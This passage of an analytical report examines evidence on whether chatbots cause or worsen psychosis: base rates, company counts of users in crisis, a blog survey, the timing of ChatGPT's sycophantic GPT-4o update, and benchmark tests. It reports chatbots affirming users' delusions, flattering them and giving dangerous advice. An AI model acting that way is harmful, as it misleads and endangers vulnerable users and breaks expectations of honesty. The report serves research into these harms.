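| Those who use ChatGPT for hours a day | 1%, or 1.6 million | 5%, or 8 million |
| First episodes among them in a year | 680 | 3,400 |
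| Those who discuss their delusions with ChatGPT | Half, or 340 | Half, or 1,700 |
| Cases that become public | 1 in 20, or 17 | 1 in 5, or 340 |

On these guesses, coincidence alone would produce between 17 and 340 public cases a year. The nearly 50 crises that *The New York Times* found are well within that range. More than 400 people contacted the Human Line Project's founder, which is above the range, but they did so over more than a year, and many were probably not psychotic. Raters found clear delusions in only 55% of the group's forms they analysed.

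The table also leaves out relapses. Roughly 4 in every 1,000 people have a psychotic disorder at any given time, about fifteen times the number who develop one in a year. Some people with an existing disorder will relapse while using a chatbot heavily, and several of the press cases involved people with a long psychiatric history.

One can just as easily choose guesses that support the opposite view. If only 1 in 200 cases became public, coincidence would account for two to nine of the known cases, and most would need another explanation.

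### A real effect could also stay hidden

By the same arithmetic, the lack of a visible epidemic should not be very reassuring. If chatbots raised every user's risk by 1%, they would cause about 2,100 extra cases a year. That is far more than all the published cases combined, yet the increase would be very unlikely to show up in national statistics.

Suppose a country normally has 20,000 first episodes of psychosis a year and half its people use chatbots. A 1% rise in the users' risk would add 100 cases. Chance alone can move the yearly total by 280 in either direction, and a new clinic or a change in how doctors record diagnoses could move it further.

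Any effect is unlikely to be spread so evenly. If ChatGPT doubled the risk for 1% of its users and didn't affect the rest, it would also cause about 2,100 extra cases. The yearly risk for each of those 8 million people would rise from 27 to 53 in 100,000. That would be a serious danger for a consumer product, but it would raise the total among users by only 1%. So chatbot use could have started psychosis in thousands of people who would otherwise have stayed well (claim 3) without any visible evidence that it has raised the number of people who fall ill (claim 4).

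### What coincidence cannot explain

The evidence for claim 1, that chatbots have affirmed delusions, would be just as strong if all of these users would have fallen ill anyway, because a base rate predicts how many users will fall ill, not what a chatbot writes to them. Coincidence might explain why Allan Brooks developed grandiose beliefs in the same month that he was talking to ChatGPT about mathematics, but it can't explain why ChatGPT assured him more than fifty times that his discovery was real.

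Coincidence also explains only the start of an illness. A person who happens to become ill while using a chatbot can still get worse because of its replies, so the calculation does little to weaken claim 2, about worsening.

### OpenAI's count of users in crisis

Three attempts at a direct count don't rely on what reporters and doctors happen to hear. The one that covers by far the most users is in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, published on 27 October 2025. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 people a week.

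OpenAI looked for these signs in real conversations, using written guides it had checked with mental health experts. It counted anyone whose messages showed such signs, whether or not ChatGPT had made that person worse.

The 0.07% is also no higher than one would expect if ChatGPT were harmless. If its users resemble everyone else, about 3.2 million of them have a psychotic disorder, nearly six times the number OpenAI's figure implies. Many of those people will be well in a given week or will not mention their symptoms, and OpenAI's category also includes mania. Still, a large number of users would show signs of psychosis even if no chatbot had made anyone ill.

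The most likely error is false alarms, which OpenAI discusses in a footnote. When a condition is rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose 500 of every million users show signs and the system catches 400 of them. If it also wrongly flags 300 of the other 999,500, it flags 700 in all, or 0.07% of users. Three in seven of the people flagged would be healthy, even though the system was right about 99.97% of healthy users. The announcement doesn't give the system's error rates, and OpenAI warns that its estimates "may change materially" as its methods improve.

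No one can convert the weekly figure into a precise yearly one. The yearly total could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same people show signs every week, to 29 million, if they are different people every week. OpenAI could narrow this range by publishing how many separate users it flagged over several months.

OpenAI's figures come from its internal classifiers and have not been independently verified, according to *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots*. The review itself misstates one of them. It gives 0.15% as the share of users with severe distress "including suicidal ideation and delusion", but OpenAI's 0.15% was for users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and psychosis had a separate figure. OpenAI's announcement reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were appropriate, but this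 doesn't show that the system can recognise a psychotic user.

### Distorted beliefs in Claude conversations

Anthropic has studied conversations with its own chatbot, Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 1.5 million consumer conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the rest for how far Claude might distort the user's beliefs, on a four-level scale from none to severe. No researcher read the conversations without the user's permission.

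The model rated 0.076% of conversations as severe, or about 1 in 1,300. This category is much broader than psychosis, though Futurism's *Psychosis Epidemic* presented the figure as a first indication of "just how widespread the issue really is". A conversation counts as severe if Claude confirms a delusion or provides fabricated information. Anthropic gives the example of a user who suspects a rare disease from ordinary symptoms. If Claude confirmed the self-diagnosis without caveats, the conversation would be rated severe, even though the user would be misinformed rather than delusional.

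The study also counts conversations rather than people. Someone who opens ten chats about a conspiracy is counted ten times, while someone who stays in one long chat is counted once. So the figure can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.07% of users, even though the two percentages are nearly identical.

Sharma and colleagues checked the model's ratings against human ratings. More than 95% were within one level of the human rating, but the scale has only four levels, so this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds. Moderate cases were about five times as common as severe ones. If the model marked one in ten moderate cases as severe, those mistakes would make up more than half of the severe total. The screening step causes a smaller error in the other direction because it missed a little over 10% of the conversations that should have been rated.

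A second figure, 0.048% (about 720 conversations), covers those in which the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief or acted on it. Typical signs were remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", and some users ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Sharma and colleagues think this is probably an underestimate, since people don't always report back to a chatbot. But it may be too high, because the users' remarks don't show what they believed before the conversation.

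The machine learning conference ICML lists *Who's in Charge?* as a poster for 2026, so outside reviewers have presumably examined its methods, but they could not have read the conversations, which are private. As with OpenAI's count, outsiders have to trust that the company applied its own definitions well.

The study is more useful as evidence for claim 1. The people in the 19 chat logs and the support group's forms came forward because they believed a chatbot had harmed them, whereas Anthropic sampled its conversations at random. The severe cases in that sample still included groups of conversations in which Claude validated stories of surveillance and stalking, or told users that their divine identity was real, using words such as "CONFIRMED". A model wrote these summaries, so they are weaker evidence than transcripts. But they suggest that chatbots' affirmation of delusions is not limited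 to ChatGPT or to people who contact researchers.

The results are mixed on claim 5, that the harm comes from training models to please rather than from users steering them. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, and those who had acted on false beliefs kept rating the chats favourably. A company that trains on such ratings would reward the wrong replies. But the users mostly asked for validation and built on it, and Anthropic concludes that reducing sycophancy is necessary but won't be enough. That may be right, although Anthropic has an obvious interest in sharing responsibility with its users.

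### A survey of blog readers

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made the only estimate of the three that did not come from an AI company. For *In Search Of AI Psychosis* (August 2025), he invited readers to take a survey without telling them its subject, and 4,156 did. He asked whether they, their family, their co-workers or any of their 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. About 1.7% said yes, and they reported 77 cases.

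Alexander assumed that each reader had 150 such people, including about fifty relatives and co-workers, for a total of 623,400 people. This gave a rate of about 1 in 8,000, which he rounded to 1 in 10,000 a year because chatbots had been popular for only about a year. To test the method, he also asked how many of these people had an identical twin or were called Michael. The answers implied 0.3% for twins and 1.2% for Michaels, compared with true figures of 0.4% and 1.3%.

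This is a clever check on the assumption of 150 people, but a friend may hide psychosis in a way he wouldn't hide his first name, which would make the estimate too low. A reader may also remember a dramatic breakdown so well that he counts someone outside his 100 closest friends, which would make it too high. Careless or joking answers also matter when only about 70 people answer yes. If 1 reader in 200 said yes by mistake, those answers would account for about 20 of the 70.

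Sixty-six of the descriptions were clear enough for Alexander to classify.

| Alexander's category | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already psychotic before using AI | 19 |
| Not psychotic before, but with major risk factors | 19 |
| No known risk factors, and now merely holding odd ideas | 16 |
| No known risk factors, and now fully psychotic | 6 |
| Not really psychosis, such as treating an AI as a romantic partner | 6 |

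He based his strict estimate of 1 in 100,000 a year on the six fully psychotic people with no known risk factors. With so few cases, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 1 in 280,000 to 1 in 48,000. These people may also have had risk factors that the readers who reported them didn't mention. A co-worker, for example, may not have known about a man's cannabis use or his first breakdown at university.

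Alexander gives an example of how an observer can get the cause wrong. One of his relatives has long had a personal theory of evolution that draws on quantum mechanics, and recently returned to it with the help of chatbots. Alexander writes that if he had known the man less well, he would have thought the chatbot had caused the theory. Readers describing a colleague lacked that familiarity, so they could have made this mistake.

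The survey had no comparison figure, but among 623,400 people, about 166 would normally have a first psychotic episode in a year. Alexander's six strict cases are about 4% of that number, and adding the 19 people with risk factors but no earlier psychosis raises the share to 15%. Coincidence would explain all six if one in 28 people who had a first episode that year happened to be visibly absorbed in a chatbot, which is easy to believe of 2025, particularly among the friends of people who read a blog that often discusses AI.

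Unlike the two companies, Astral Codex Ten released most of its data, so readers can repeat the calculation, though they can't use the data to check the diagnoses, which came from friends and relatives. Alexander offers his figure only as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and for that purpose it was better than having no figure.

### National trends since 2023

Any test of claim 4 has to allow for how fast psychosis was already increasing. Daniel Myran and colleagues examined the Ontario records of 12.2 million people born between 1960 and 2009. According to HealthDay's *Incidence of Psychotic Disorders Higher in More Recent Birth Cohorts* (2026), new cases among people aged 14 to 20 rose by 60% between 1997 and 2023, while the rate among those aged 21 to 50 was stable or fell.

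The study appeared in February 2026, but it can't be used to test for an effect of chatbots. According to 2 Minute Medicine's *The incidence of psychotic disorders has increased in more recent birth cohorts*, the data end on 31 December 2023, thirteen months after ChatGPT's release and more than a year before the first press stories. Nearly all of the rise in incidence happened before ChatGPT was released.

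The findings matter more as a warning about future figures. A 60% increase over 26 years averages about 1.8% a year, so the yearly rise among Ontario's teenagers was already larger than the 1% effect in the example above. Diagnoses also came earlier. The University of Ottawa reports that people born in 1990–1994 were 74% more likely to have a diagnosis by age 20 than those born in 1975–1979, but only about 38% more likely by 30. If the rate for young people is higher again in 2026, a newspaper could easily blame chatbots for an increase that began in the 1990s.

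Better services may explain part of the rise. *Psychosis Soars in Younger Generations* notes that Ontario greatly expanded its early psychosis programmes over two decades, which would lead doctors to diagnose more young people, and sooner, even if no more of them were ill. Publicity about AI psychosis could similarly increase diagnoses by prompting families to seek help they would not have sought before.

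As of October 2026, there were no known registry or insurance data that could be used to answer the question for the years since 2023, so there is no direct evidence for or against claim 4.

Even when such data arrive, national totals will be a poor way to detect anything but a large effect. Comparing heavy users with similar light users would work much better. To have an 80% chance of detecting a doubled risk, researchers would need to follow about 160,000 people for a year, half of them heavy users. Detecting a 1% rise in the same way would take more than a billion people. A country with good health registers could run the smaller study if enough people let researchers link their medical records to their chatbot accounts.

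## When cases began, compared with changes to ChatGPT

If training models to please users causes the harm (claim 5), cases should rise after a company makes its chatbot more agreeable and fall after it makes the chatbot less so. Similar evidence from dates helped show that thalidomide caused birth defects. OpenAI made ChatGPT noticeably more agreeable in April 2025 and less agreeable that August, so researchers have checked whether the dates of chatbot cases follow this pattern.

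### What OpenAI changed

| Date | Change to ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| 13 May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| 10 April 2025 | For paying users, ChatGPT begins to draw on all their past chats |
| 24–25 April 2025 | An update makes GPT-4o much more agreeable |
| 28–29 April 2025 | OpenAI withdraws the update |
| 3 June 2025 | Free users begin to get a lighter version of the wider memory |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o as the default model |
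| 3 October 2025 | OpenAI changes how the default model answers distressed users |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI removes GPT-4o from ChatGPT |

These dates come from OpenAI's pages, including *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) and *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), which OpenAI has updated several times.

The April update is the best documented of the changes. During training, OpenAI scores a model's replies with several reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". A few days earlier, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had given a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. The updated model flattered people, validated their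 doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

A few of OpenAI's expert testers thought the updated model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the company's launch tests measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released it and later said the decision was "the wrong call".

OpenAI's admission that rewarding users' approval probably helped make a model too agreeable is good evidence for half of claim 5, because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own mistake. But OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so rewarding approval may have been only part of the cause. The admission also doesn't show whether the agreeable replies made anyone ill.

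### An update that lasted five days

The withdrawn update can explain very few of the cases, because people used it for five days at most. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so those five days amount to about 80 million user-months (a user-month is one person using it for a month). That is 0.6% of all user-months between December 2022 and mid-April 2026, on the estimates below. Even if the update had multiplied every user's risk by ten while it lasted, it would have added about 5% to the total number of cases.

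Two of the best-known cases also began when the update was not in use. Jacob Irwin's began in March 2025, before its release, and Allan Brooks's began in May, after OpenAI had withdrawn it.

A better version of the argument blames GPT-4o as a whole. OpenAI went back to an earlier GPT-4o that it described as more balanced, but that model was still a good deal more sycophantic than its successor, GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that, in early tests on real traffic, sycophantic replies were 69% rarer with GPT-5 than with the latest GPT-4o for free users, and 75% rarer for paying users. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6% in separate tests with prompts designed to elicit them. OpenAI was measuring a product it was launching, but its results are consistent with many users' complaints that GPT-5 was cold.

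None of these tests included the models that GPT-4o replaced in 2024, so they can't show that ChatGPT became more agreeable in May of that year. GPT-4o also changed during its first year, when OpenAI made five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. Many people used it only some of the time. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users* explains that free users could send it a limited number of messages before ChatGPT switched them to the older GPT-3.5.

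### The Vanderbilt cases and the growth in users

Of the 28 patients whom the Vanderbilt raters classed as having AI psychosis, 24 (86%) had their chatbot use documented after GPT-4o's release. The abstract of the preprint, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, linked the cases to "the more sycophantic GPT-4o". The journal version says only that the high number of cases "coincides with documented sycophancy in that model". For the sycophancy, it cites OpenAI's statement about the April 2025 update, which came almost a year after the date the researchers used to divide the cases.

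Still, 24 out of 28 looks like a lot. The hospital notes cover forty and a half months, 23 of them after the release. If cases had arrived at a steady rate, about 16 of the 28 would have come after the release.

But far more people were using ChatGPT by then, so a fair comparison needs the number of user-months before and after May 2024. One can estimate this from the figures OpenAI has released. Gülen (2025), in *400M users and counting*, lists 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 200 million in August 2024, 300 million in December 2024 and 400 million in February 2025. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, who gave 500 million for the end of March 2025 and 700 million for early August. The figure was 800 million by October and 900 million by the end of February 2026.

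The calculation below assumes that the number rose in a straight line between these dates and stayed at 900 million after the last one. There is no weekly figure for the first eleven months, so the lower estimate for that period assumes steady growth from zero to 100 million, and the higher one assumes that ChatGPT reached 100 million within two months and stayed there.

| Period | Months | Average weekly users | User-months |
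|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 to early November 2023 | 11.2 | 50 to 91 million | 0.6 to 1.0 billion |
| Early November 2023 to 12 May 2024 | 6.2 | 132 million | 0.8 billion |
| 13 May 2024 to March 2025 | 10.6 | 276 million | 2.9 billion |
| April 2025 to 15 April 2026 | 12.5 | 758 million | 9.5 billion |

The period after GPT-4o's release accounts for 12.4 billion of the 13.8 to 14.2 billion total user-months, or 87% to 90%. If the risk per user had stayed constant, about 25 of the 28 cases would be expected to come after the release, and the hospital recorded 24.

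The Vanderbilt dates don't suggest that GPT-4o was more dangerous than earlier models, but with so few cases, they are only weak evidence that it was equally safe. The 95% confidence interval around 86% runs from 67% to 96%. If 88% is the right figure for comparison, the hospital's findings are consistent with GPT-4o having either tripled the risk per user or cut it by 70%.

### How far the calculation can be trusted

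The main weakness of this comparison is that it uses worldwide user counts to represent the psychiatric patients of one hospital in Tennessee. Americans may have taken up ChatGPT earlier than people elsewhere, in which case a smaller share of the patients' user-months came after GPT-4o's release in May 2024. If that share was 75%, the expected number of cases after the release is 21, and 24 or more would occur by chance about one time in seven. The dates would therefore still not be good evidence against GPT-4o.

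*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) used the same kind of interpolation to estimate how many Americans use any chatbot in a given week. Its estimate rises about sevenfold, from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. This is close to the sixfold growth it gives for ChatGPT alone, so counting every chatbot would make little difference. The estimate can't show whether Americans started using chatbots earlier than people elsewhere, because it assumes that Americans were about 18% of ChatGPT's users throughout.

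Correcting other errors would raise the expected share above 88%. Existing users also began to use ChatGPT more. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) tracked web traffic and found that ChatGPT sessions per household tripled between October 2024 and July 2025. Most of this growth came from households that hadn't used it before, but the published breakdown implies that sessions per household also rose by about 30% among those already using it. Heavy use is typical of the reported cases, so hours of use would measure exposure better than the number of users, and would probably put even more of the exposure after May 2024.

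People's reasons for using ChatGPT changed as well. In May 2025 OpenAI wrote that people were using it for "deeply personal advice", which the company hadn't seen as much a year earlier. Someone who asks about her marriage or her purpose in life may be more at risk than someone who asks for a recipe. The average risk per user could therefore rise even if the model stayed the same.

Clinicians also became more likely to record chatbot use. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) reports that the 17 press cases in Hamilton Morrin's first review came from articles published between April and June 2025. That publicity alone should have increased the share of recorded cases that fall in the later period.

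The notes also mention ChatGPT in only 15 of the 28 cases. In the other 13, the patient may have used ChatGPT without anyone recording it, or may have used a different chatbot, which a change to GPT-4o could not have affected.

Finally, cases that began after GPT-4o's release did not necessarily involve GPT-4o. On the same estimates, about 56% of the user-months after May 2024 came after GPT-5 became the default, so many of the 24 cases may involve people who were talking to that less agreeable model.

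### The support-group reports

The Human Line Project's dates are more informative because the project asks on its forms when the harm happened. Of the 185 accounts, 86 include a month and year, and Morrin and colleagues found that most of those 86 cases began between April and September 2025.

Growth in users can't explain this pattern by itself. Those six months account for only about a third of ChatGPT's user-months up to 2 February 2026, when the researchers' data end. Another 30% or so came after September, when there were more users than ever. If the risk per user were constant and reporting were complete, onsets should have stayed high through the autumn and winter.

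GPT-5's replacement of GPT-4o on 7 August could explain why few reported cases began later, but reports of recent onsets would have been scarce even if people were falling ill just as often. The forms that the researchers analysed also begin on 7 August, so people reported earlier onsets in retrospect, often months later. For a later onset to be included, someone had to develop symptoms, recognise them or worry a relative enough, find the group and fill in the form, all by 2 February. The accounts that give a duration have a median of four months of symptoms, and someone who fell ill in mid-October and recovered after four months would have been too late.

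Earlier cases may be undercounted too. The group started only in spring 2025, when the press stories began. A woman whose husband became deluded in May 2023 had no such stories to read, and might never have connected his delusions to the chatbot. Publicity, the group's start date and the closing date could together produce a peak in mid-2025 without any change in the model.

Morrin and colleagues are cautious about the peak. They mention growing use, the April update and ChatGPT's wider memory as possible explanations.

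Memory is a serious alternative to flattery as an explanation, because it can carry a delusion from one chat into the next. Before the April 2025 memory update, only notes ChatGPT had saved carried over. OpenAI says memory has made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company has no evidence of a broad effect. Paying users got the memory update two weeks before the update that made ChatGPT more agreeable, so we can't separate the effects of the two by counting cases by quarter, or even by month.

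Several other things happened that spring. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), which dates changes to the product, lists new image generation in late March and three new models in April. Fortune (2025) reported that a conference host said Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told him ChatGPT's user base had doubled in a few weeks. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's published figure, which was still 500 million at the end of April. If the user base did double, the number of coincidental cases would have jumped in the same month as the other changes.

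### After GPT-4o was gone

No published study appears to compare case rates before and after GPT-4o's removal in February 2026. The support group's data end eleven days before the removal, and the Vanderbilt notes end two months after it. The removal would also make a poor test. OpenAI (2026) said only 0.1% of users were still choosing GPT-4o each day. OpenAI had withdrawn the model when GPT-5 arrived, then restored it for paying users who missed its warmth. Those still using it in 2026 were probably unusually attached to it, and might have had a higher risk with any model.

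August 2025 is a more useful date, because OpenAI changed the default model for hundreds of millions of people who had not chosen to switch. If GPT-4o's agreeableness caused many of the cases, the rate per user should have dropped within months. This test is imperfect because OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for some users and, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates GPT-5 tone to sound warmer after user feedback*, gave GPT-5 a friendlier tone. In October, OpenAI made another change that, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), reduced unsatisfactory replies to people in distress by 65% to 80%. That change could lower the number of cases even if the model flattered users as much as before.

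The Vanderbilt researchers could try this comparison with the records they have. If the risk per user was the same under both models, about 11 of the 24 later cases should have begun while GPT-4o was the default and 13 afterward. If the risk was three times as high under GPT-4o, the split should be closer to 17 and 7. The researchers would need to date the start of each illness, because a patient who became deluded in June might not reach the hospital until September.

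Researchers could separate the effect of ChatGPT's memory from that of its flattery by comparing paying users with free ones. Both groups got the agreeable update in late April, but paying users got the wider memory on 10 April and free users got a lighter version in June. If memory matters most, cases among free users should have risen later. Researchers could look for the effect of publicity among users of other companies' chatbots, who read the same newspapers but didn't get OpenAI's updates. The support group's forms include too few of these users for that comparison, with only eight accounts of Gemini and seven of Claude. The chat logs that UCSF and Stanford plan to collect would help establish when cases began.

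OpenAI may already have better data than any of these. Before it releases an update, it runs an A/B test, giving the new version to some users while others keep the old one. It did this with the April update and with GPT-5. OpenAI could go back and count how many users in each group showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If it assigned users at random, growth in users, publicity and the opening date of a form could not explain a difference between the groups, because both would have had the same press coverage, the same season and the same kinds of people. At OpenAI's own estimate of 0.07% a week, it would need about 34,000 users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. Detecting a 20% increase would take more than 600,000 in each. A test lasting a few days would miss delusions that take weeks to develop, and a more agreeable model might only encourage people who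 were already ill to write more about their beliefs.

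## Experiments with chatbots and with people

Counting cases by date can't separate the effect of flattery from the effects of everything else that changed in the same months. An experiment could, because researchers decide who gets which chatbot. The most direct experiment would randomly assign healthy volunteers to months of conversation with a flattering or a blunt chatbot and count how many became psychotic, but no ethics committee would allow it. Researchers have instead sent delusional messages to chatbots with no real user at risk, tested mild flattery on ordinary people, and simulated a user mathematically.

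### Real conversations replayed to newer models

In the newest of the chatbot tests, *DelusionEval* (August 2026), Jared Moore and colleagues used 589 excerpts, averaging about 19 messages each, from the chats of 18 people who reported delusional spirals. The excerpts add no new cases because they come from the 19 users' chat logs that Moore had already studied. The researchers gave each model a conversation up to one of the user's messages and recorded its reply. They then returned to the original text and moved on to the user's next message, so no reply could change what came later and every model answered the same messages.

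GPT-5.1 judged the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour, in five groups. The table shows two of the groups for some of the models.

| Replies from | Delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion | Relationship behaviour, such as expressing romantic interest |
|---|---|---|
| The original chatbots | 86.2% | 67.0% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 36.0% |
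| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 11.2% | 7.1% |

Comparing the newer models with the second run of GPT-4o is safer than comparing them with the first row, because the researchers chose these excerpts for their harmful replies. GPT-4o wrote most of those replies, and it did much better in the second run. The original chats may also have involved stored memories and hidden instructions that the replay lacked.

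An older model, GPT-4 Turbo, showed delusional behaviour in 32.3% of its replies, compared with 50.3% for GPT-4o. This is useful evidence that GPT-4o was more likely to go along with delusions than the older model, because OpenAI's published comparisons did not include the models that GPT-4o replaced. It isn't conclusive, because most of the excerpts came from GPT-4o's own conversations, and a model may more readily continue text in its own style.

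A model that scores low for delusional behaviour can still be unsafe. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, scored about 13%, but it discouraged harm in only 5.0% of the replies checked for this, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. Failures to discourage self-harm also became more common in longer conversations, rising from 30.0% to 41.1% when the researchers put another 350 earlier messages before the excerpts.

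An OpenAI model judged the replies, OpenAI's models got some of the best scores, and OpenAI and Google supported the study. The figure *DelusionEval* gives for agreement with human raters appears to be Gemini's, from the earlier study of chat logs. If so, it doesn't show how accurate GPT-5.1 was. But a biased judge is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 70% to 11%.

### How the earlier conversation changes the reply

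Nicholls, Hutto and colleagues (2026), in *"AI Psychosis" in Context*, examined the effect of conversation length more closely and had people score the replies. One researcher talked to GPT-5 through the ordinary ChatGPT interface while playing "Lee", a depressed and withdrawn man who comes to believe that the world is a computer simulation. After 116 turns, the chatbot had taken the name "Anima", claimed to be becoming conscious and was helping Lee log evidence for the simulation.

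The researchers then tested five models with questions about topics such as stopping medication or hiding beliefs from a psychiatrist. Before each question, they included none of Lee's conversation, the first 50 turns or all 116. Nothing in the input indicated that the earlier replies were not the tested model's own. Raters who did not know which model they were reading scored four risky and four protective behaviours from 0 to 3.

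| Model | Average risk | Average safety |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.91 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.60 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 version | 1.51 | 0.37 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.26 | 2.41 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.12 | 2.35 |

GPT-4o's risk score rose from 0.77 with no conversation history to 1.50 with 50 turns and 2.12 with all 116. Claude and GPT-5.2 became more protective as the history grew. Grok gave risky responses even with no history. When a user described an evil figure in his mirror, it told him to hammer an iron nail through the glass and recite a psalm backwards.

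These results come from one invented conversation and nearly always one reply per question. That is enough to separate the top three models from the bottom two, because the gap is so large, but not to rank the models within each group.

In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of an imaginary month. The fictional user is stressed, isolated and short of sleep, and drifts from odd experiences into psychotic ideas. Four raters recorded when each model started treating this as a possible mental health problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on day 3 and GPT-4o on day 22. Four models never did, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Both versions of GPT-5.1 did, but they never suggested that the user take a break from the chatbot.

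*The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) had earlier tested eight models and found Claude Sonnet 4 the safest. A clinician wrote the test's 16 scripts, each a conversation of twelve messages. GPT-4o mini scored each reply from 0, if it challenged the delusion, to 2, if it amplified it. The average score was 0.91. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.26, GPT-5 0.42, GPT-4o 1.08 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.34. Models did worse when the user only hinted at a delusion or a dangerous plan, which may be why Claude Sonnet 4 did so badly with a user who deteriorated gradually. A model's rank therefore depends a good deal on the script.

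### Single messages and a control group

In *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, Elaine Shen and colleagues sent 79 psychotic messages and 79 similar but ordinary ones to three versions of ChatGPT in August 2025. Their test used no conversation history, but unlike most of the others, it included ordinary messages for comparison. Clinicians who did not know which version had replied rated each answer as completely appropriate, somewhat appropriate or completely inappropriate.

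| Version of ChatGPT | Odds ratio for a worse rating | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Auto | 9.08 | 4.24 to 21.02 |
| GPT-4o | 14.15 | 6.12 to 37.23 |
| Free version, without an account | 43.37 | 18.44 to 112.80 |

A second analysis put the free version's odds ratio at about 26, which the preprint described as "26 times more likely". That overstates the result, because odds are not probabilities. If 5% of the ordinary messages got a poor answer, an odds ratio of 9 would mean that about 32% of the psychotic messages did, roughly six times the rate. An odds ratio of 43 would mean about 70%, or fourteen times the rate. Those are still bad results for a product with hundreds of millions of users.

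Amandeep Jutla, one of the researchers, said they saw no difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5, according to PsyPost's *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately*. The confidence intervals are too wide to show that the two were equally bad. But OpenAI had reported far fewer sycophantic replies with GPT-5, so if sycophancy were the main reason for poor answers to psychotic messages, one might have expected a clear improvement. The test may have missed an improvement that appears only in long conversations, since GPT-4o's replies to Lee became much worse as the conversation history grew.

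### What identical messages can show

When every model receives the same messages, consistent differences between the replies must come from the models. The tests therefore refute the strongest version of the steering argument, which holds that a chatbot only gives back what the user puts in. In *Lost in Delusion*, which used simulated users who adapted to the replies, the choice of model was the strongest predictor of failure. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 went along with a delusion in fewer than 5% of their replies, compared with 53% to 61% for three small open models.

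The tests don't show that approval training caused the models to respond differently. The models also differ in size, in training text and in how their developers trained them to handle a crisis. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 almost certainly had some training on human preferences too, yet they resisted Lee's delusion. A model trained on approval can evidently still resist delusions, at least when other training counteracts the approval training.

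Flattery may also be the wrong thing to measure. Nicholls and colleagues scored praise separately from acceptance of the delusion and found that the two did not consistently occur together. The 2024 version of GPT-4o praised Lee only mildly (1.00 out of 3) and was the least warm of the five models, but it scored 2.13 for accepting what he said as true. A company could remove all the compliments from such a model without stopping it from accepting delusions, which is the more dangerous behavior.

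Lee's original conversation is evidence for user steering. Lee, a researcher, set out to have a delusional conversation with GPT-5, the less sycophantic model, and succeeded within 116 turns. He was playing a part and escalated gradually, much as people do when they try to get around a model's safety rules. A real user might escalate in the same way without meaning to.

### Flattery and ordinary quarrels

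None of these tests involved a person who might come to believe something false. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, which Myra Cheng and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026, reports experiments with more than 2,400 people. In one of them, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either tended to affirm them or did not. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot were more convinced afterwards that they had been right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

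This is good evidence that agreeable replies can change what ordinary people think, because participants were randomly assigned to the chatbots. But the change is much less serious than a delusion. A woman who becomes surer that she was right to miss her sister's wedding has not lost contact with reality, and she may be right. She may also change her mind when her sister calls, whereas a deluded person would not. The experiments measured opinions immediately after a short exchange, while the people in the 2025 reports talked to chatbots for weeks.

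A study of this size also could not detect psychosis, since fewer than one in 2,400 people would normally have a first episode in a year. An average shift in opinion is weak evidence of how the few vulnerable people would react, since they might react far more strongly than everyone else or about the same.

The participants' preference for the sycophantic chatbot is relevant to claim 5 but fits both explanations. If people like agreeable replies, a company that trains on their ratings will get an agreeable model. The same preference would lead a user to regenerate a blunt reply and keep a flattering one, whatever the company had done.

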